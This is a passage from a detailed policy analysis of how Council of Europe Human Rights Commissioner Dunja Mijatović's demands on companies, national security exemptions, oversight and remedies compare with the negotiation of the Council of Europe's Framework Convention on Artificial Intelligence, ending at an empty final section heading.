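# Dunja Mijatović and the Council of Europe's AI Convention: what she asked for and what the treaty provides

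## The Commissioner's office and how the treaty was negotiated

Dunja Mijatović, from Bosnia and Herzegovina, was the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights from April 2018 to the end of March 2024. During the last two years of her term, governments negotiated the first binding international treaty on artificial intelligence, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention), whose full title also refers to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. She had no vote on its text but could give advice in public. She did so sparingly, in a recommendation of May 2023, in her activity reports, and in a statement of March 2024 published during the negotiators' last meeting.

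The Council of Europe is an international organisation in Strasbourg that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is not part of the European Union. By its own description, reproduced in lcbackerblog (2024), it has 46 member states, 27 of which also belong to the EU. The other 19 include the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye. All 46 have joined the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights enforces. The Committee of Ministers, made up of the members' foreign ministers or their deputies, takes the organisation's decisions. Its Parliamentary Assembly, which consists of members of national parliaments, gives an opinion on draft treaties before the ministers adopt them.

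### The Commissioner's mandate

The Committee of Ministers created the Commissioner's office by a resolution adopted in Budapest on 7 May 1999. The Council of Europe (1999) had circulated a draft two weeks earlier. Under the resolution, the Commissioner is a "non-judicial institution" and acts independently and impartially. The Commissioner identifies shortcomings in the law and practice of member states, advises on how to prevent violations, and may issue recommendations, opinions and reports. The office may contact governments directly and act on information from anyone, including private individuals, but it may not take up individual complaints.

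Member states must make this work possible, for instance by supplying information in good time, but they do not have to follow the advice. The resolution also does not give the Commissioner power to amend, delay or veto a treaty.

The Parliamentary Assembly elects the Commissioner for a single six-year term from three candidates put forward by the Committee of Ministers. Because Commissioners cannot be re-elected, they can use their only instrument, public criticism, without fear that annoyed governments will deny them a second term.

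The mandate is also limited geographically. The Commissioner's task is to get the Council of Europe's 46 member states to respect human rights. The resolution does not forbid comment on other governments, but its provisions on advice, reports on shortcomings and the right to information all concern the member states. The United States, Canada and Japan took part in the AI treaty negotiation as non-members. When Mijatović told "states" what the treaty ought to contain, she was most naturally addressing the governments that had set up her office, and it would be a mistake to read every general remark as aimed at the United States.

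### Who sat in the committee

Between 2019 and 2021, a preparatory committee, the CAHAI, studied whether a treaty on AI was feasible and what it might contain. The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over in January 2022 with instructions to negotiate one. The voting rule was the same in its first terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), and in those in force when it finished, the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023). Only the governments of member states were members, with one vote each. Other participants could send representatives "without the right to vote".

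The participants without a vote were a large and mixed group. They included the Commissioner's office, which had the same status as the Parliamentary Assembly and the European Court of Human Rights. The European Union also had no vote of its own, although its 27 member states each had one. The European Commission spoke for the EU on matters within the EU's exclusive competence, under a mandate of November 2022.

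Eleven non-member states, often loosely called the observer states, also took part. Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States did so because they hold permanent observer status with the Council of Europe. The 2022 terms of reference added Israel, and those for 2024 also listed Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay. Australia was the last to join. According to the Council of Europe's *9th Plenary Meeting* (2024), the Committee of Ministers admitted it on 13 December 2023, when the CAI had already finished its second reading of the draft. Cameroon, Ecuador and Ghana appear on later lists of the committee's observers, but not among the negotiating states listed in the treaty's explanatory report.

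According to the same explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), 68 civil society and industry representatives attended as observers. They included Human Rights Watch, the International Chamber of Commerce, AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decision-making, and ENNHRI, the European network of national human rights institutions. These institutions are public bodies that monitor human rights in their own countries, and the Commissioner's mandate requires the office to co-operate with them.

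### Influence without a vote

On paper, then, the United States and the Commissioner were equals. Neither could vote. In practice their positions were far apart.

Voting had limited importance in the CAI's negotiations. Under the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021), only permanent "steering committees" settle matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. Ad hoc committees such as the CAI vote only on procedure. On substance they make unanimous recommendations or, if that proves impossible, a majority recommendation that records the dissent. The Committee of Ministers then decides. Delegates working under such rules look for wording that nobody will refuse, so a strong objection counts even if the objector has no vote.

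Under the same rules, a committee could vote on a proposal from a non-voting participant or observer if a member sponsored it, so Mijatović's office could have proposed text through a sympathetic government. The official reports of the plenary meetings of January 2023, January 2024 and March 2024 record no proposal from her office, but this is weak evidence that it made none, because the reports seldom attribute proposals to anyone.

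The main difference between the non-voting states and the other non-voters was access to the drafting. The CAI had a Drafting Group prepare the text and restricted the group to "potential Parties" to the treaty. This admitted the United States, which could sign the treaty, but excluded campaign groups, which could not. On a plain reading, the criterion also excluded the Commissioner, since an office of the Council of Europe cannot become party to a treaty.

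Accounts differ on how this arrangement came about. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* relayed a report by the news outlet Euractiv that the United States had asked for a closed group so that countries' positions would not become public. Euractiv's anonymous sources said the committee never formally agreed to this. They said the secretariat, under American pressure and keen to secure an American signature, wrote the proposal into the minutes as though the committee had agreed. The Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023), the official report of the January 2023 session, describes the restriction as a decision the committee had taken the previous September.

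The question of the minutes matters less because the European governments had a chance at the January session to undo whatever Washington had asked for in September, and chose not to. Several civil society observers had written to the chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, asking for a place in the Drafting Group or at least permission to watch. Schneider asked the voting members whether they wished to revise the decision. Four member states spoke in favour of closer observation, but the committee kept the rule.

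*The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) argued that closed drafting was at odds with the committee's own terms of reference, which called for an "inclusive consultation process". Schneider answered that a plenary open to all participants and observers would come before and after every drafting session, and that everyone would receive the new wording with reasons and could propose changes. Outsiders could therefore comment on a compromise, but could not hear the argument that produced it or see which government had given way.

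The other source of influence was a country's ability to sign the treaty or refuse. The Council of Europe wanted a treaty for the world, not just for its own members. When the text was ready, Secretary General Marija Pejčinović Burić said in a Council statement that it would be "a global instrument, open to the world". Such a treaty loses a good deal if the countries where the largest AI companies are based don't join. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* reported during the last round of talks that the United States, Canada and Japan had no vote, but that the treaty would have less power and reach without their signatures. The United States, which wanted private companies left out, could in effect offer its participation in exchange for wording, while Mijatović had nothing comparable to offer or withhold. US leverage still depended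 on how much the 46 governments wanted its signature, because they remained free to adopt a stricter text without it.

### The calendar

The CAI first met in Rome on 4–6 April 2022, according to Global Partners Digital. The Committee of Ministers later moved the CAI's deadline from 15 November 2023 to 30 April 2024. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* lists the drafts the CAI published: a revised "Zero Draft" in February 2023, a consolidated working draft in July 2023 and the outcome of the second reading in December 2023. The CAI approved the text at its final plenary on 11–14 March 2024. The Parliamentary Assembly gave its opinion on 16 April, the Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May, and the first states signed it in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

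Mijatović's term ended on 31 March 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Irishman Michael O’Flaherty to be Council of Europe’s new Commissioner*. She was therefore in office throughout the drafting and left 17 days after the committee finished, nearly seven weeks before the ministers adopted the treaty. In her farewell statement, which the Council of Europe (2024) published on 30 March, she said AI and the environment needed continued attention but did not mention the treaty.

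Because of their timing, her two main interventions had very different chances of influencing the treaty. The recommendation of 9 May 2023 came out during the first reading, when most of the text was still open. By January 2024, Schneider was asking delegations not to make new proposals or reopen the passages printed in black, which they had provisionally settled, and to look for compromises on the passages in red. At that meeting, delegations were still discussing the treaty's scope, including national security, defence and the treatment of private actors. Mijatović's statement of 13 March 2024 came on the third day of the four-day final plenary.

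Participants without a vote seem to have had little influence by the end of that plenary. ENNHRI made a statement of concern about both the content of the draft and the way the committee had examined it. The Council of Europe's *10th Plenary Meeting* (2024) records that the committee "took note" and sent the text to the ministers.

### Legal terms, and "Unboxing AI"

A *framework convention* is a treaty that sets out general principles and lets each party decide how to carry them out, sometimes with more detailed agreements to follow. Countries that join the AI Convention must address the risks that AI poses to human rights, but one may pass a new statute while another relies on existing law, official guidance and industry agreements. According to the explanatory report, which is a guide to the treaty and not an authoritative interpretation, all of these are possible measures, and the Convention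 is not meant to create new human rights. Each party applies its existing human rights obligations to AI, and these differ between parties. The European Convention on Human Rights, for example, binds Norway but not the United States.

Human rights law mostly restrains the state, whose officials may not torture, censor or spy at will. But it also imposes *positive obligations*, which are duties to act, including to protect people from private parties. If a private firm's recruitment software systematically rejects disabled applicants, a state that has no law against this and offers no way to complain may itself be in breach, even though no official was involved with the software. Companies do not sign human rights treaties, so human rights law reaches them mainly through these obligations on states. Mijatović relied on positive obligations in her follow-up recommendation, the Council of Europe's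 *Human rights by design* (2023), where she described member states as the "principal duty-bearers".

The *necessity and proportionality test* applies to the many rights that a state may restrict for good reason, such as privacy or freedom of expression. The restriction must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim, and go no further than that aim requires in a democratic society. Police with legal authority to run face recognition at one railway station while they search for an abducted child might pass the test, but they would have great difficulty justifying its use across the whole city for years in case it proves useful. National security is a legitimate aim, but measures taken to protect it are still open to review and must be necessary for that purpose.

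Mijatović had applied these ideas to AI well before the CAI existed. On 14 May 2019 she published "Unboxing AI", a ten-step recommendation to national authorities, which the Council of Europe announced the same day in a press release, *Unboxing artificial intelligence* (2019). She asked governments to assess an AI system's effect on human rights before acquiring, developing or deploying it, to hold private companies to human rights standards, and to provide transparency, public consultation, independent oversight and effective remedies.

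## What Mijatović asked for in 2023

On 30 and 31 March 2023, Mijatović, the Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights, met 30 heads and senior representatives of national human rights structures in Amsterdam. The term covers national human rights institutions, ombudsman offices and equality bodies (public bodies that work against discrimination). She wanted to hear how governments had carried out "Unboxing AI", her 2019 recommendation. The participants asked for a more comprehensive approach based on human rights, and said it was hard to get information about automated decision-making, including in public administration. In her statement at the end of the meeting, *National human rights structures play a key role in addressing the impacts*, Mijatović said that one or more fully independent authorities with adequate resources must supervise AI and investigate complaints about it.

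Anne Gaspard, co-director of Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, and Debbie Kohner, secretary-general of ENNHRI, moderated one session, according to Equinet's *Safeguarding equality in Europe*. Both networks had access to the treaty negotiation as observers in the CAI. In April ENNHRI and Equinet (2023) sent the committee a joint statement on Chapter VII of the draft, which dealt with oversight. They proposed amendments to guarantee that national supervisory authorities would be independent and properly funded, and could investigate individual complaints and issue decisions. Mijatović was asking governments for much the same thing, though she published no amendments of her own, and it is hard to tell who influenced whom.

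The recommendation that the Council of Europe published on 9 May drew on what Mijatović heard in Amsterdam. Each of its seven chapters includes an unattributed quotation from a participant. These quotations are blunter than her own prose but easy to mistake for it. Participants said that "the voice of businesses is overamplified in all AI discussions" and complained about software "often bought from third countries". Mijatović addressed her own text to the member states, and it does not mention the United States or any other non-member government in the negotiation.

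### Why the rules should cover companies

Mijatović began her chapter on the private sector by complaining that, since 2019, member states had been slow to pass laws to prevent and remedy human rights abuses by AI companies. She suggested they might be waiting for the Council of Europe and the EU to finish their texts. She did not accept this as an excuse, because states already had a duty to protect people from abuses by third parties, and that duty continued during the negotiations.

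On this view, the 46 member states already had a duty to regulate companies under the European Convention on Human Rights, and would keep it even if the AI Convention left companies out. The treaty's wording therefore matters a little less for Europeans than the later dispute might suggest. A European government would also find it harder to explain why it objected to writing the duty into the treaty.

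She argued for covering private companies because they control the AI market and do most of the development, largely for commercial reasons. She also argued that states have positive obligations, which make them answerable when they fail to prevent or remedy the harm a company does. Rules that applied only to public authorities would therefore miss many of the systems that matter most to people, such as those that assess whether a customer can repay a loan.

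One of her examples is a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna on an algorithm that a food-delivery company used to set the conditions for its riders' access to work. The court found indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. A law on the use of AI by public authorities would not have covered the algorithm, because a private company was using it to deal with its own riders. The court could act because discrimination law already applied to private companies.

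Even so, the judges could not examine the system properly. They criticised the company for not disclosing its operating rules or the criteria it used to calculate each rider's statistics. Mijatović cited this as evidence that companies withhold the information people need to obtain a remedy. She asked states to let courts, regulators and national human rights structures compel AI companies to disclose detailed information about their systems. She also wanted new AI laws to respect the rule that reverses the burden of proof in discrimination complaints. It makes sense to ask for both, since a rider who cannot see how an algorithm works will struggle to prove that it is biased.

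Governments were relying almost exclusively on data protection law to deal with private AI companies, and Mijatović thought this was not enough. Data protection authorities can impose fines for violations of privacy, but discrimination and restrictions on free expression are different kinds of harm. Some AI systems also threaten human rights without processing personal data. A program that allocates police patrols using only neighbourhood crime totals might be an example. She found the same narrow focus in governments' plans for business and human rights. Twenty-one of the 46 member states had prepared such a plan, but few plans dealt explicitly with AI. Luxembourg's did, but it also seemed to rely on data protection law.

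She also wanted public authorities to carry out a human rights impact assessment before and after deploying an AI system, and to publish the results. They would have to consider whether the risks remaining after mitigation were necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. She saw public purchasing as a way to put pressure on companies, and wanted authorities not to buy or use a system if its developer refused to provide the information for an assessment. In 2022 the Netherlands had become the first member state to make such assessments mandatory for public institutions, and the CAI was preparing its own methodology.

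### Industry's influence and the argument about growth

AI companies had themselves been calling for regulation since 2019. Mijatović wrote that these calls had downplayed human rights and seemed to come at least partly from a wish to shape the rules. She said governments should consult the industry but must not let it "unduly influence" the outcome. She named no companies and, beyond insisting that human rights remain central to any law, did not say how to tell consultation from undue influence.

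Mijatović most wanted to rebut the argument that AI is too technical for governments to regulate effectively, at least without risking economic growth. She said this argument, which the private sector often promoted, dominated the debate and had made senior policymakers reluctant to deal with AI's harms.

She answered the point about complexity by comparing AI to traffic and financial markets. People understand and follow traffic rules though most are not engineers, and societies regulate financial markets though most people are not economists. Likewise, a legislature can set up procedures to protect people from AI without every member understanding how a model works.

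This is a good reply to the claim that AI is too complicated to regulate, but it doesn't show that regulation is cheap. She had much less to say about growth. In the recommendation she argued that regulation would prompt "alternative innovation", and that governments which delayed it might miss the chance to use AI to strengthen human rights. A participant in the Amsterdam meeting made the stronger claim that regulation would stimulate innovation and not kill the industry. By January 2024, according to the Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights' *Annual Activity Report 2023* (2024), Mijatović had emphasised that regulation was no obstacle to growth and had "prompted new and better innovation in the past". Neither the recommendation nor the report gives an example, although car safety would have been an obvious one. Her legal argument doesn't depend on this claim, because a state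 has a duty to protect people even when compliance costs companies money.

### Supervisors with the power to suspend a system

The recommendation comments most directly on the content of the Convention in its chapter on oversight, where Mijatović wrote that it was "not yet clear" whether the treaty would oblige its parties to set up national authorities to supervise compliance. She repeated that independent and effective oversight was crucial if member states were to meet their obligations, and described what a proper supervisor would look like, but she did not write that the treaty must require such authorities. The press statement for the launch, the Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights' *Ensure human rights in the era of AI and unleash its potential*, repeats the call for independent oversight without mentioning the Convention. Her comment on the treaty seems to be a hint to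 the negotiators in a document meant mainly for national governments.

The supervisor she described would be independent both formally and in practice. It would investigate companies as well as public authorities, handle complaints and report to the public. If a human rights violation had been established, it could suspend the deployment or use of the system. Elsewhere in the recommendation she went further and asked for courts, regulators and national human rights structures to have the power to impose moratoriums, delete datasets and destroy systems produced by unlawful data processing.

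Mijatović wanted supervisors to spot risks early and prevent violations, and she criticised governments that tested a system on the public and offered remedies later. But as she worded it, the power to suspend a system applies only after a violation. She said a public authority should have assessed the system beforehand, but she did not explain what a supervisor should do if it looks dangerous before it has harmed anyone.

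Mijatović accepted supervision by a new authority, an existing one, or a combination of several institutions, as long as the supervisors had enough money and expertise and worked closely with national human rights structures. Spain was setting up a separate agency, while the EU's draft AI Act would let governments choose between a new authority and an existing one. She had doubts about the growing practice of giving the work to data protection authorities, which rarely had the mandate or the knowledge to deal with human rights as a whole. She was also unimpressed by ethics committees like those France and Finland had created, because states are legally bound by human rights standards and not by ethical principles.

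### The list in her annual report

The annual report, dated 22 January 2024, contains a more compact set of demands. Mijatović wanted a legal framework that would:

- protect people from human rights violations by private as well as public actors;
- set out clear criteria for deciding which risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law are unacceptable;
- give victims of violations an effective remedy, as Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires;
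- oblige member states to guarantee effective independent oversight.

She very probably had the AI Convention in mind, although the passage does not name it. An obligation on "member states" can come from a treaty but not from a national law, and "human rights, democracy and the rule of law" is the phrase in the Convention's title. She also presented the report to the Committee of Ministers and the Parliamentary Assembly, the two bodies that would deal with the Convention's text after the CAI.

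Three of the four demands restate what she had written in May. The demand for criteria for unacceptable risks is new in this form. In the recommendation she had asked public authorities to weigh the risks of each system, rather than asking legislators to decide in advance what makes a risk unacceptable. The annual report attributes this new demand to her but gives no date for it.

It may have come up in one of her less public discussions. On 28 June she talked about the regulation of AI, among many other subjects, with the European Commission against Racism and Intolerance, a Council of Europe monitoring body. On 12 December she joined an online workshop on AI and human rights law at Stanford University, held under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The workshop is the only item under AI in the Council of Europe Commissioner for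 Human Rights' *4th Quarterly Activity Report 2023* (2024).

The annual report's list of the main events she or her staff attended in 2023 includes no CAI meeting, and its AI section mentions no speech or social media post about the treaty. She gave far more attention that year to the war in Ukraine, the flight of more than 100,000 Armenians from Karabakh and the treatment of migrants than to AI.

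### Spyware and national security

Neither the 2023 Recommendation nor the annual report discusses whether the Convention should exempt national security. Mijatović's closest text on the subject is *Highly intrusive spyware threatens the essence of human rights*, a comment she published as Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights on 27 January 2023. It concerns Pegasus, a program that can take over a smartphone without any action by the owner and turn it into a microphone and camera. Journalists had revealed a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers of potential targets, including human rights defenders, reporters and opposition leaders.

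Mijatović accepted that governments have a duty to ensure security and may need sophisticated surveillance to do it. She then applied the usual human rights test to Pegasus. A surveillance law must specify whom the authorities may watch, for what offences and for how long, but Pegasus exposes everything on a phone and everyone near it, so she thought its use could hardly ever be lawful. Surveillance must also have a legitimate aim, and she wrote that in most cases governments appeared to have used national security as a pretext for spying on their critics. She found it difficult to imagine a threat that would make such an intrusion proportionate. She called for a strict moratorium on the export, sale, transfer and use of these tools, and for surveillance laws with judicial review and parliamentary scrutiny.

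The comment mentions neither AI nor the Convention. The Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights' *1st Quarterly Activity Report 2023* (2023) lists it under AI and human rights, while the annual report lists it under data protection. Mijatović herself connected spyware to AI in May, when she cited its continued use as an example of governments' slow response to the risks of AI. In the same document she asked for laws to cover all AI systems that could interfere with human rights, whatever sector they were meant for. Read literally, this includes the intelligence services, but she was arguing against laws that dealt with one industry or one right at a time, and she did not apply the point to security.

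Given these views, Mijatović probably would not have welcomed a broad exemption for national security. But her spyware comment rests on the European Convention on Human Rights, which would still bind the security services of all 46 member states even if the AI treaty exempted them. The comment shows what she thought existing law required of those services, but not what she wanted the new treaty to add.

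## The dispute over companies and national security, and her statement of March 2024

The United States wanted the Convention to cover public authorities' use of AI but not private companies' use. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, drew on interviews with seven people, most of whom took part in the talks, and found that American negotiators held this position from the beginning. They made one exception, for companies acting on behalf of public agencies, because Congress had already given the executive the power to set contractors' terms. Under this proposal, the treaty would have covered a company screening benefit claims for a government department, but not the same company screening job applicants for a supermarket.

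The United States said it could not promise more. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and President Biden's executive order on the subject applied largely to federal agencies. If his negotiators had accepted a duty to regulate companies, they would have committed the United States to laws that Congress had not passed.

This was a real constraint, but it also suited American industry. The Software and Information Industry Association and two other technology groups urged the Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, not to support binding requirements for the private sector. According to SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts*, they worried about surrendering regulatory authority to "an unelected European body". That worry was misplaced, because each country would have carried out the treaty through its own laws and authorities. Industry was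 less vocal in the CAI, the committee that negotiated the treaty. Hoxtell reports that company representatives realised early that the treaty would not directly create new duties for them, and far fewer of them came to the plenaries after July 2023.

### Opt in or opt out

Euractiv reported on 6 June 2023 that the United States, with support from the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel, had proposed an "opt-in" at a plenary the week before. The treaty would apply to public bodies, and a country could extend it to companies by making a declaration when it signed or ratified, or later.

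The European Commission prepared to resist an exemption for companies. Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector* reported in January 2024 that the Commission believed such an exemption would weaken human rights protection in the private sector and conflict with international law. The Commission also wanted the treaty to match the EU's AI Act, which regulates both public and private bodies. It was wary of going beyond the AI Act unless this strengthened human rights.

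Mijatović spoke to the Parliamentary Assembly on 22 January, the day before the CAI's next plenary opened. In her speech, *Presentation of the 2023 Annual Activity Report* (Mijatović, 2024), she called for "stringent regulation" of digital technologies and told the parliamentarians that member states had to protect people from violations by "either private entities or state actors". This was the point in dispute, but she did not mention the treaty.

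The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom had threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies, according to the law firm Akin Gump's briefing *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*. Of the five, only the United Kingdom had a vote. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* reports that the European Commission offered an "opt-out" to meet American concerns, but the plenary ended in deadlock.

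Under an opt-out, the treaty would cover companies unless a country declared otherwise. A government could exempt its companies under either model, but an opt-out would require it to announce that it was exempting them from a human rights treaty, while under an opt-in it could say nothing. The default would also matter for governments with no strong view, which might never make a declaration.

The Europeans were in a weak bargaining position. The AI Act would regulate companies in the EU whatever the treaty provided, so EU governments would lose little at home by giving way. According to Hoxtell, Germany, France, Spain, several other EU states and the European Commission cared more about getting many countries to join than about an ambitious text.

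### The options in the December 2023 draft

The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December set out three ways of dealing with companies in Article 3, but contained neither the opt-in nor the opt-out. Suppose that a tax office and a bank both use AI to decide which people to investigate for fraud.

Option A applied the treaty to any AI activity with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so a country would have had the same duties for a tax office as for a bank. Option B applied the treaty to public authorities and those acting for them, and required countries to take "appropriate steps" to realise its aims in the private sector. Protection for the bank's customers would then have depended on what their government considered appropriate. Option C had the same broad scope as A but separate rules on implementation. A country would have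 had to ensure that the tax office complied, but for the bank it would only have had to take steps to address risks "progressively".

Option B was the closest to the American position, but even it required countries to do something about companies. Option C appeared to favour full coverage, but it set no deadline, so a government could have spent many years moving towards it.

The draft also contained four competing clauses on national security and a separate one on defence.

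| Proposal | What it would have allowed | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security, option A | Not applying the treaty to AI that protects "essential" national security interests, including foreign intelligence | Compliance with applicable international law, including human rights law, and respect for democratic institutions and processes |
| Security, option A2 | Much the same | Compliance with international law, with no mention of democratic institutions |
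| Security, option B | Any measures a country "determines are necessary" for its national security | Consistency with its obligations under international law |
| Security, option C | Restricting the application of the treaty's provisions | The activity must be necessary to protect essential security interests and comply with international law |
| Defence | Excluding AI used for national defence altogether | None |

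Option B would have let each government judge its own case. Option C came closest to the necessity and proportionality test because it kept security activities within the treaty and allowed restrictions only where the activity was necessary. But it did not require a legal basis or mention proportionality.

All four security clauses required compliance with international law, but countries have accepted different obligations under it. In September 2023 the Conference of INGOs (CINGO), which represents international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, asked the negotiators either to leave national security out of the text or to allow only restrictions that were lawful, necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* also answers the argument that the European Convention on Human Rights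 would apply to the security services anyway, pointing out that it would not apply to those of the United States, Canada, Japan or any other non-member that joined the treaty.

### Who wanted the security exemption

According to Hoxtell, American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security rather than exempt it. They argued that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, would then have to accept rules for their security services in order to join. They also thought that democracies should not make exceptions for themselves if the treaty was to set a global standard.

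EU governments insisted on exempting national security because they regard it as a matter for each member state. They had already argued successfully for leaving it out of the AI Act. They gave the European Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty, and the Americans eventually accepted the exemption.

The evidence for the European side of this account is strong. Digital Watch reported in January 2024 that the European Commission supported excluding AI systems developed exclusively for national security and defence. The evidence for the American side comes from 2025 interviews with an unnamed government participant and a civil society representative. The government participant may have wanted to present the United States favourably, but the civil society representative had less reason to.

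The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies and exempt the security services, while the United States wanted roughly the reverse. Mijatović apparently wanted it to cover both, which would mean she disagreed with each of the two most influential delegations on one of the main issues.

Campaigners also wanted the convention to cover companies and national security. In January 2024, according to CADE, hundreds of AI experts signed an open letter, sponsored by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, urging negotiators not "to abdicate our rights". About a hundred organisations, including a European federation of military associations and trade unions, signed ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), which called for the convention to cover the public and private sectors equally, with no blanket exemptions for national security or defence.

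On 11 March, when the final plenary opened, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) publicly warned that the draft could prove "a missed opportunity" (EDPS, 2024). The EDPS, who oversees data protection in the EU's institutions and had worked on the treaty as part of the EU's delegation, criticised the draft's vague provisions, its possible restriction to public authorities and its lack of "red lines" prohibiting the most dangerous uses of AI.

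### The statement of 13 March 2024

Mijatović issued her statement two days later. The text published by the Council of Europe is under 300 words. She wrote that she had followed the negotiations closely and wished to "reiterate" her position. She then made five demands.

She began by asking for "unambiguous obligations" on the countries that joined. The December draft was ambiguous in several articles, where the words "seek to" stood in square brackets to mark wording the negotiators had not agreed on. One of these articles would require countries either to ensure or to "seek to ensure" that people are told when they are interacting with an AI system. Under the weaker wording, a country that failed to ensure this could argue that it had tried, whereas under the stronger wording the failure would be a breach.

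She wanted states to have a positive obligation to create laws and regulations that effectively protect people from all human rights violations, whether by "public or private sector actors". This would not have bound companies directly, but it would not have solved Washington's problem, because the United States would still have needed new laws from Congress.

An opt-in falls short of this demand because a country could join the treaty without ever regulating a company. The EU's opt-out also falls short because it would allow the same result. The "appropriate steps" in the December draft might have been enough if a government chose to legislate, but not if it issued guidance instead. Mijatović was therefore asking for more than the European Commission had offered to settle for in January.

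Her third demand was that any exemptions from the treaty's scope should be "based on law and necessary and proportionate in a democratic society". This is the usual necessity and proportionality test, so its resemblance to CINGO's wording does not show that she took it from the campaigners. She accepted that there could be exemptions, but because she wrote "any", her condition applied to those for national security, defence and research, and also to companies if the Americans got the exemption they wanted.

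It is less clear how the test would work. Courts normally apply it to a particular measure, such as an intelligence agency's use of face recognition at a demonstration, but an exemption from a treaty's scope removes a whole field of activity, so nobody has to justify individual measures under the treaty. Mijatović may have meant that the negotiators should justify each exemption before including it, or that a government should justify itself every time it relied on one. The second reading would give people more protection and is close to option C in the December draft. A blanket exclusion of defence would be hard to justify on either reading.

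She also called for "clear criteria for identifying and banning unacceptable risks", to apply across all the countries that joined. A bracketed paragraph in the December draft required each country to have a mechanism for banning or suspending certain uses of AI but gave no criteria for choosing them, so one country might have banned a system that its neighbour considered harmless. The EDPS wanted the treaty itself to prohibit certain uses, and pointed out that the Council of Europe had banned human cloning in a protocol to its biomedicine convention. Mijatović asked for criteria rather than a list, and gave no example of a use she would ban.

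Finally, she wanted the treaty to guarantee victims an effective remedy that meets the standard of Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights, with a right to human review of automated decisions. If software stopped someone's housing benefit, for instance, that person could insist that an official review the case. The December draft recognised "the importance of human review" but did not create a right to it. It provided for procedural guarantees "in accordance with the applicable domestic and international law", which might mean very little in a country whose law provided few. Article 13 already bound European governments, so this demand would have made the most difference in countries outside the Council of Europe.

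### Changes from her earlier list

She added the test for exemptions and the right to human review to the demands she had made in her annual report of January 2024. She also made it explicit that the criteria for unacceptable risks should lead to bans.

Her March statement surprisingly left out independent oversight, although she had again called for "independent oversight structures" in her January foreword to the annual report. The December draft already provided for an oversight mechanism, so she may have thought that this demand was being met and used her few sentences for the issues still in dispute. This is only a guess, because the draft was already a month old when she repeated the demand in January.

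### What she did not say

Mijatović did not name the United States or any other country. She did not use the words "national security" or mention the opt-in, the opt-out or the closed drafting sessions. Her sentence on exemptions implicitly covers national security, but given the two sides' positions, it was at least as much a criticism of EU governments as of the US government.

Campaigners were more direct. AlgorithmWatch pointed out that one of the non-member states in the negotiations was the United States, which is home to most of the largest technology companies and has a well-known interest in protecting Silicon Valley.

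Mijatović was usually willing to name governments. *1st Quarterly Activity Report 2024* (Mijatović, 2024) records that in the same month she called on Azerbaijan to release imprisoned journalists and criticised the United Kingdom's Rwanda bill in Politico. In such cases she criticised only European governments, in keeping with her mandate. That may explain why she did not mention the United States, but not why she also left out the United Kingdom, a member state that supported the American position on companies. The simplest explanation is that she was commenting on a draft treaty and not on anyone's conduct in the negotiation.

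She does not seem to have been more explicit elsewhere. The quarterly report lists only the statement under AI and describes it as a call on "member states" to base the treaty firmly on human rights. The report does not mention her demands about companies and exemptions.

On 18 March the German organisation Just Access, which had signed the open letter published by ECNL, released a podcast interview with her. The quarterly report summarises her remarks on how social media and AI polarise society, on the rule of law and on environmental protests. Neither this summary nor the episode description of *Human Rights in Europe today* (2024) mentions the treaty, though she may have mentioned it briefly in the interview.

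In her last major speech, at the Congress of Local and Regional Authorities on 26 March, she praised the Council of Europe for adopting 50 binding legal texts since the turn of the millennium (Mijatović, 2024, *Speech at the 46th Session of the Congress*). She did not mention AI or the AI treaty, which the CAI had finished 12 days earlier. The Council of Europe's list of her general speeches includes none devoted to the treaty.

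### A statement on the third day of four

According to CADE, the question of companies was still open during the final week, so her statement did not formally come too late. But it contained no draft wording, and the governments had been arguing over companies for more than a year. By then the question was how much the EU would concede to get the United States to sign. Her statement could have given delegations that already wanted to hold out an independent authority to cite, but it seems unlikely to have changed the instructions of the others.

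She was most likely to succeed on points where the negotiators already had competing texts, such as the exemptions. Common criteria for bans were much less likely to be adopted because they would have required new provisions, and in January the CAI's chair had asked delegations to stop proposing those.

The timing was also unlucky. On 13 March, the day of her statement, the European Parliament passed the AI Act, which made it even easier for the EU to compromise in Strasbourg. The statement also seems to have attracted little attention. Her quarterly report records more than 460 news items about her work since January and describes the coverage by topic, but lists none about the AI treaty.

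The text could in principle still change after the plenary. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), the Committee of Ministers sent it to the Parliamentary Assembly on 20 March. The parliamentarians might have used Mijatović's demands as a checklist, but she was no longer in office when they debated the text.

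## How the final treaty compares with her demands

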